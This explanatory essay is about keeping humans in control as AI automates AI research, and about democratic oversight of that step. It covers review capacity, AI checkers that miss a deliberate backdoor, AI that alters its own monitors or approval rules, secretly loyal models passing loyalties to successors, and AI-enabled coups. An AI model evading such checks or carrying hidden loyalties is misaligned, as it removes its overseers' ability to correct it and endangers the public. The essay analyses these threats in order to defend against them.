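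In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability doesn't give people more time to check, and He and colleagues cite older research warning that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with it.

People may also lose the ability to check AI's proposals. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues describe, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This shows that AI can hinder learning, but not that it makes experts lose skills they already have. Still, a company that hires researchers who have always worked with AI may eventually have few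 people who can judge what its AI proposes.

Some OpenAI staff already describe something close to this. Researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another had written, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier.

The companies' own statistics don't show how widespread this is. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. That could be because Claude is making fewer mistakes or because staff are noticing fewer of them. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of whether staff understand the work.

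### How much can a team read?

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each spend four hours a day reading code carefully at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 12,000 lines a day. Suppose each AI agent makes ten changes a day of 60 lines each, about the median size that He and colleagues found in April 2026. The team can then keep up with 20 agents, or two per reviewer.

| Agents | Changes a day | Share left unread | Time for each change if reviewers must sign them all |
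|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0% | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 14 seconds |

The assumptions about speed matter less than the number of agents. Even if the reviewers read twice as fast, they would still leave 60% of the work of 100 agents unread. Anthropic runs far more than 100 agents, though presumably much of their work never needs review.

A rule that a person must sign every change would make things worse here. With 100 agents, reviewers would spend 2.4 minutes on each change when each needs 12, so their signatures would mean very little. They would do better to choose a fifth of the changes at random and read those properly. This would give them an 89% chance of seeing a fault that appears in ten changes but only a 20% chance of seeing one that appears in a single change, so sampling works well against repeated faults but poorly against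 a single act of sabotage.

### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Weston and Foerster of FAIR, Meta's AI research group, proposed a different goal for AI research, which they called "co-improvement". Developers would build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. The AI would get better with human help, and the people would become better researchers by working with it.

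They think this would be faster than pursuing full autonomy because AI can't yet improve itself alone, and people and AI are good at different things. They expect AI to become much better at collaboration once developers build tests and training data for it, as happened with coding. Past breakthroughs also took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, so a good research partner could bring the next one sooner.

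They argue that their approach is safer because people can see what is happening and steer it at every step. An AI told to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. They also hope that people and AI together will find better safety methods, perhaps even a way to build AI that is provably safe.

Weston and Foerster offer no measurements for the claim about speed, but Anthropic's test of research judgement provides some indirect evidence. The best model usually improved on a researcher's unhelpful direction, but when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People and models therefore seem to make mistakes in different places, and a team could beat either alone if it knew whose suggestion to follow. But starting with a human's idea didn't help Anthropic's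 automated safety researchers, so people may contribute more by choosing problems than by suggesting methods.

The proposal is also not a complete alternative to RSI, because Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain a necessary part of decisions even then, but people would be necessary only because a rule required them.

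### When people become the slowest part

Whatever tasks people keep will eventually hold up the rest, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose that people do a tenth of the research at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people would. The team's speed, compared with people working without AI, is:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

An AI that did everything alone would work s times as fast. To make up for the difference, human guidance has to make each piece of work more valuable. For the team to progress as quickly as the AI alone, the value has to rise by a factor of:

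1 + 0.1 × (s − 1)

| Speed of AI | Speed of the team | How much more valuable human guidance must make the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 10.9 times |

If AI is twice as fast as people, human guidance only has to make the work 10% more valuable, which seems likely while AI is bad at choosing goals. If AI is a hundred times as fast, guidance has to make the work nearly eleven times as valuable. Weston and Foerster's claim about speed is therefore plausible now but may not stay true.

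Co-improvement could delay that point by making people faster too. If AI assistance doubled their speed, the last figure in the table would fall from 10.9 to 5.9. A shortage of chips would also help, because people could make decisions while experiments waited to run.

Once people are the slowest part of the process, a company can either slow everything else down or stop waiting for them. The programming essay *the final bottleneck* suggests slowing the input, and gives the example of Pi, a software project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. The company that He and colleagues studied instead began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. An AI company trying to stay ahead of its rivals has a strong reason to do the same.

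### AI that checks AI

People can have an AI checker pick out the changes that most need their attention, instead of reading every change or a random sample. This is already common in software. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a figure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that more than one in five reviews there involves an AI agent.

In the earlier example of ten reviewers and 100 agents, if 10 of the day's 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, the team would find two of them on average by reading 200 changes at random. If a checker first flags nine of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, the reviewers have 108 changes to read. That takes them just over half the day, and they find nine faults instead of two.

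That is a huge improvement, but it depends on the checker working as well as people think. If it caught only three of the ten faults, close to the rate Anthropic estimated for its own automated reviewer, it would still be better than reading changes at random. But reviewers who believed it caught nine would think that one fault had got through when seven had. They might also trust the checker too much and read the unflagged changes less carefully, which would be another case of automation bias.

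The team can test the checker by spending spare time reading a random sample of the changes it didn't flag. If the checker misses seven faults a day, the reviewers have about a 55% chance of finding at least one on any given day and a 98% chance over a five-day week, so they would soon learn not to trust it. But if it misses only a single deliberate backdoor, they have about an 11% chance of finding it. A checker that shares the author's training is also most likely to miss the faults that the author didn't recognise.

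The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the task. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight methods in its real work. They argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves that the review is adequate. People also have to understand the code that runs the checker, or they will have the same problem supervising the checker.

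### Testing the people

If control depends on people understanding the work, their understanding could be tested. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and, at short notice, questions the people responsible for it. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. Together they must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main choices. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. If they fail, the company must pause any release or internal use that depends on the work until they fix the gap in their understanding.

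The audits could cover a small sample. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Such audits are a practical way to discover that a company has broadly stopped understanding its own research, though no frontier company has tried them yet. They test only whether staff understand the work, so the company would still have to show that the work stops when staff refuse to approve it.

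### Which decisions must stay human?

People can't keep every step on the research checklist for themselves without giving up most of the benefit of automation. They could let AI write the code and run the experiments but still decide which goals the research pursues, which major training runs go ahead, and whether to change the oversight itself.

The last of these protects the others. It covers the monitors, the logs, the tests a successor must pass, the agents' permissions and the rule requiring human approval. If an AI could change these, it could remove the need for human approval or make a bad successor look good.

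These decisions are rare enough for people to make them properly. If a company faced 40 a month, the ten reviewers in the example could spend a combined 20 hours on each. But thousands of changes too small to reach this level can also shape a successor, so people would still need to sample the routine work. They would also need to see some of the raw evidence, because an AI that writes every summary can influence what people decide.

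Not everyone wants to keep people in this role. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, whose research agenda is to fully automate AI research without human inspection, and Recursive, a startup that openly pursues RSI and uses automated review. Both groups acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

Others want people to stay in control but disagree about whether they can. Amodei says that machines may take over particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, while people keep the final say, according to Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling unchecked RSI. Even Barak, who puts his hopes in AI monitoring, thinks people would soon lose control on the current path, thezvi reports. Roon objects that incentives lead organisations, whatever their original goals, to hand more and more of themselves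 over to AI, because those that do so succeed.

thezvi is more pessimistic than Barak. He knows of only one plan that avoids handing control to AI and isn't at least as likely to fail, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. This objection is much stronger against superintelligence than against today's systems, whose major training runs people can still understand and refuse. OpenAI's proposed cap on how far AI may exceed people is an attempt to keep it that way. Without some such limit, people could keep the formal right to make all three kinds of decision long after they had stopped being able to follow the reasons for them.

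## Who should decide, and could the public's choice take effect?

If staff at an AI company understand every major proposal, have time to consider it and can refuse it, then people control the research. But those people all work for one company, and the rest of the world has had no say. OpenAI's condition for full autonomy requires both human control and "informed democratic choices".

The main argument for a wider choice is that everyone shares the risk, while the first gains go to whoever owns and runs the companies. Suppose that losing control would cost each person 100 units. Someone who would gain g units from success does better by going ahead if the risk x is small enough that:

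(1 − x) × g > x × 100

A person who would gain 1 unit should accept a risk of up to about 1%, and a shareholder who would gain 10 should accept up to about 9%. They could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether to start. If success brought ordinary people 100 units and shareholders 110, their limits would be 50% and 52%. The conflict therefore almost disappears when the benefits are large and widely shared, though whether they will be shared is also a political question.

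The step may also be irreversible. Voters can usually undo a bad decision by electing someone else, but not if a self-improving process has escaped human control. A decision to wait is easier to reverse, though reversing it would not help people who had died during the delay.

Experts understand the technology and can estimate its risks better than voters can, but expertise doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking, or for whose benefit. Elected governments already decide how safe aircraft must be without putting aircraft design to a vote. It is harder to decide which voters to ask. The leading companies are mostly American, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic decision in the United States would leave out nearly everyone who shares the risk.

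### What the polls have asked

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could make it safe and control it. With that confirmation, opposition might fall from 64% to 30%. The strong public support that the October 2025 statement requires is therefore possible, at least in principle.

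The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this issue and has read too much into its own poll. Only 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development, but in an institute press release Max Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence." People who want regulation or have no opinion don't necessarily oppose a race. Most respondents also expected developers to build superhuman AI anyway, a less quoted result from the full analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

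Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slowdown. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People in both parties were concerned, Democrats more than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). The gap was smaller in a Politico poll that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes, where 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

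| Poll of US adults | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| Politico, 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 | Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
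| Quinnipiac, 30 Sept 2026 | National | Which of four policies should AI companies follow? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, Oct 2026 | National | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives offered. It was 48% when the choice was to pause or continue, and 30% when people could also choose to slow down. In a third poll that month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few of the 2,051 respondents wanted to stop AI completely. That poll's margin of error was 2.5 points, and sampling error can't explain such large differences between the polls.

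Questions about China show the same effect. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more and 23% said staying ahead did, so a politician could cite a poll for either priority. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested different wordings on 1,007 likely voters in June and found that a majority preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules.

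None of the questions in the table mentions recursive self-improvement. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* asked about AI that can improve itself recursively, but its respondents were only Live Science readers who chose to take part. The national polls show that most Americans want more caution, but not whether people would accept waiting longer for a cure in return, or would let AI run research alone between reviews.

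### A small group with obedient AI

People could lose the power to choose even if AI does exactly what it is told. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, some of whom may refuse.

Suppose a coup needs 20 groups, such as army units and ministries, and each has an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, all 20 cooperate about 1% of the time. If AI takes over the work of 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is about 33%. Real groups watch one another before choosing sides, so the true change could be larger or smaller.

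Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect after the military deploys the system. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

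Automated research makes the last two easier. A company might gain a large lead with few staff involved, and a secretly loyal model that helps train its successor might pass the loyalty on. In a fully autonomous process, no employee would need to look at the training data. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries about a surprise seizure of power, and he includes companies among those who might attempt it. The public seems to share the concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

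Better software doesn't supply an army, a police force or food, and rivals only a few months behind would also have AI that could help resist a coup. These are fairly strong reasons to doubt that the head of a company could seize power. They are weaker for a head of government, who already commands an army and may be able to order a company to cooperate.

Another reply is that people can build safeguards in advance. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Amodei would let a court or legal review panel switch off autonomous weapons, and would ban their use inside the country. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's.

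Sharing access to a model can conflict with a limit on self-improvement, because locking the model away protects it from theft but leaves only a few insiders with access. Giving courts, legislators and evaluators supervised access would ease that conflict, though each new user makes the model harder to secure.

### Institutions that no longer need citizens

People could lose influence even if nobody plans a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use it, and each step may look sensible. But people who can no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse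 to serve have less bargaining power. The effects can also reinforce one another. For example, a company that earns more from AI may spend some of the money lobbying for weaker rules.

AI research could be an early example. The 1,386 employees who signed July's open letter had some influence because their companies needed them. A company whose research ran without people could ignore such a letter more easily.

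States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many can pay for services and police without taxing their citizens much, and their governments are often less accountable to them. Norway remained democratic, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive if people build them before the money arrives.

Critics of the argument reply that citizens could still vote to tax AI and share the proceeds. Democratic governments don't ignore pensioners, even though they no longer work. AI that serves its users well could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. Amodei suggests universal basic income or capital accounts if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

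Those replies are good as long as governments still obey election results. Pensioners have working relatives and live in states that need workers, so their position tells us little about a country that needs hardly any. The argument remains speculative, since no country has been through such a change, and AI at Anthropic was still mostly helping staff in autumn 2026. If the argument is right, though, the public would have to secure its powers while institutions still depend on people.

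### Legislatures and the speed of AI

Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something of great strategic importance. The company in the earlier example took 120 days to get from one model to the next, so it would produce about six generations during a two-year debate. With a 90-day waiting period, it would still produce nearly five if older models continued the research.

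Lawmakers who write laws early may target the wrong risks. Amodei says that rigid safety lists in Anthropic's own policies tended to divert effort to things that turned out to matter little. For that reason he first supported disclosure laws, including ones in California, New York and Illinois, and only later called for power to block models. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that he now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can add to.

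How much the delay matters depends on what the law allows in the meantime. If a company may remove people from its research until Congress forbids it, delay lets the company go ahead. The law could instead forbid the step until Congress approves it, which is the kind of default the Sanders and Casar bill uses for advanced AI as a whole. That default suits a risk that may be irreversible, but it would also let a determined minority block a safe system indefinitely.

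An agency can decide faster than a legislature, but voters can't remove its staff. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the agency to judge the evidence.

### The call of 21 September

Governments have also tried to act together. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. Its signatories insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make three requests:

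1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

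Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The missing signatures matter a great deal because the companies closest to automating AI research are American and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. The requests are also modest. The leaders didn't explicitly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories also didn't mention recursive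 self-improvement or ask for the public's consent. They include ministers from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where citizens can't vote out their rulers. Such a government could keep AI under human control without giving its people any choice.

The countries that signed do have one strong source of leverage, access to their markets. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI development, halt work on recursive self-improvement and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Losing the German, Canadian and Australian markets would cost an American company a lot of revenue. But the company could accept the loss and keep using unreleased models at home, where self-improvement happens.

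Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call among the work it builds on. It drew a different mix of supporters, including Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories plan a shared format for comparing risk assessments and early warnings of serious control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth. That criticism is fair because the text is voluntary, but shared incident reports would give legislators better evidence than they have now.

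### Could a UN body enforce anything?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. At 120 days per generation, a company could build about eleven generations of models between those dates.

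A promise to keep people in charge of research would also be harder to verify than limits on uranium, which inspectors can measure, because it leaves little physical trace. If enforcement went through the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto it. Aguirre's institute reports that Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A UN body without the two countries could still train evaluators, collect incident reports and agree on tests, so that it was ready if they later joined. But it would represent governments, and citizens could influence it only through them.

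### Courts and citizens' assemblies

Courts could act sooner than a treaty could, since some of the relevant law already exists. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a treaty would take years and companies would carry on in the meantime. In his view, people are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and hacking laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

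This would probably deter careless testing of the kind that led to the July attack. It would do less to prevent a first, irreversible loss of control, because courts mostly respond to harm that has already happened, and no fine could undo that loss. A judge can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm, but only if somebody knows about the activity and shows that it threatens them. People outside an AI company usually wouldn't know which model is training the next one or how risky it is.

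A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of ninety-nine citizens and a chair began considering abortion in November 2016. They recommended changing the constitution, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018.

Unlike people answering a poll, members of an assembly on AI could ask what would be lost by a delay, hear from people who disagree, and say what evidence would change their minds. An assembly of ninety-nine people is too small to measure public opinion precisely, but it can show what ordinary people conclude after studying a question. It would be too slow to approve each new model. It could still recommend how much risk is acceptable and which decisions must stay with people, and a legislature could put those recommendations into law.

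Whoever chose the expert witnesses could steer a citizens' assembly, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Politicians could also ignore the result. Ireland's assembly mattered because a binding vote followed, and there is no global equivalent of that vote.

### Who controls the regulator?

Each of these options gives someone power over AI, and critics doubt that whoever holds it would use it well. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves, without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

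A regulator could approve whatever a powerful company wants, or a president could use the regulator to block a company that had offended him. If it blocked all but one company, that company would have the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Amodei's earlier essay addresses some of these dangers. He would limit the blocking power to four named risks and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't explain how. He thinks AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

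Hot Air (2026) argues that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic, which it says has built or funded the only organisations able to do the evaluations. The commentary is partisan and doesn't show that any evaluator has gone easy on the company. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the acceleration threshold when the company said they hadn't, which is some evidence of independence. Still, few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked or hope to work for the companies they would inspect. A law could bar evaluators from taking money from those companies and require them to wait before joining one.

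Most Americans have little faith in the leaders of AI companies, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. That is a reason to divide the power to decide. One body could set the thresholds and another run the tests, with published reasons and a right of appeal to a court. To guard against capture, the law could require both bodies to approve taking people out of the research loop but let either one stop it. This would slow approval, and either body could abuse its veto.

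### When other countries don't ask their citizens

The last objection is that if a democracy pauses to consult its citizens, a state that doesn't consult its own may make the choice first. If a Chinese company built fully autonomous AI during an American debate, neither country's public would have decided. In response, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and safety rules, deny chips to outsiders and admit new members that meet its standards. The coalition might gain time for a democratic choice, but its members would have to use that time to consult the public.

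A government that skips the debate to stay ahead in the AI race takes the choice away from its own citizens as well. That would be justified only if consulting them would lose the race, and losing would leave them with even less say. Consulting them now would cause very little delay, because no model can yet build its successor alone. A legislature could require companies to keep people in the process without slowing any research they can do today.
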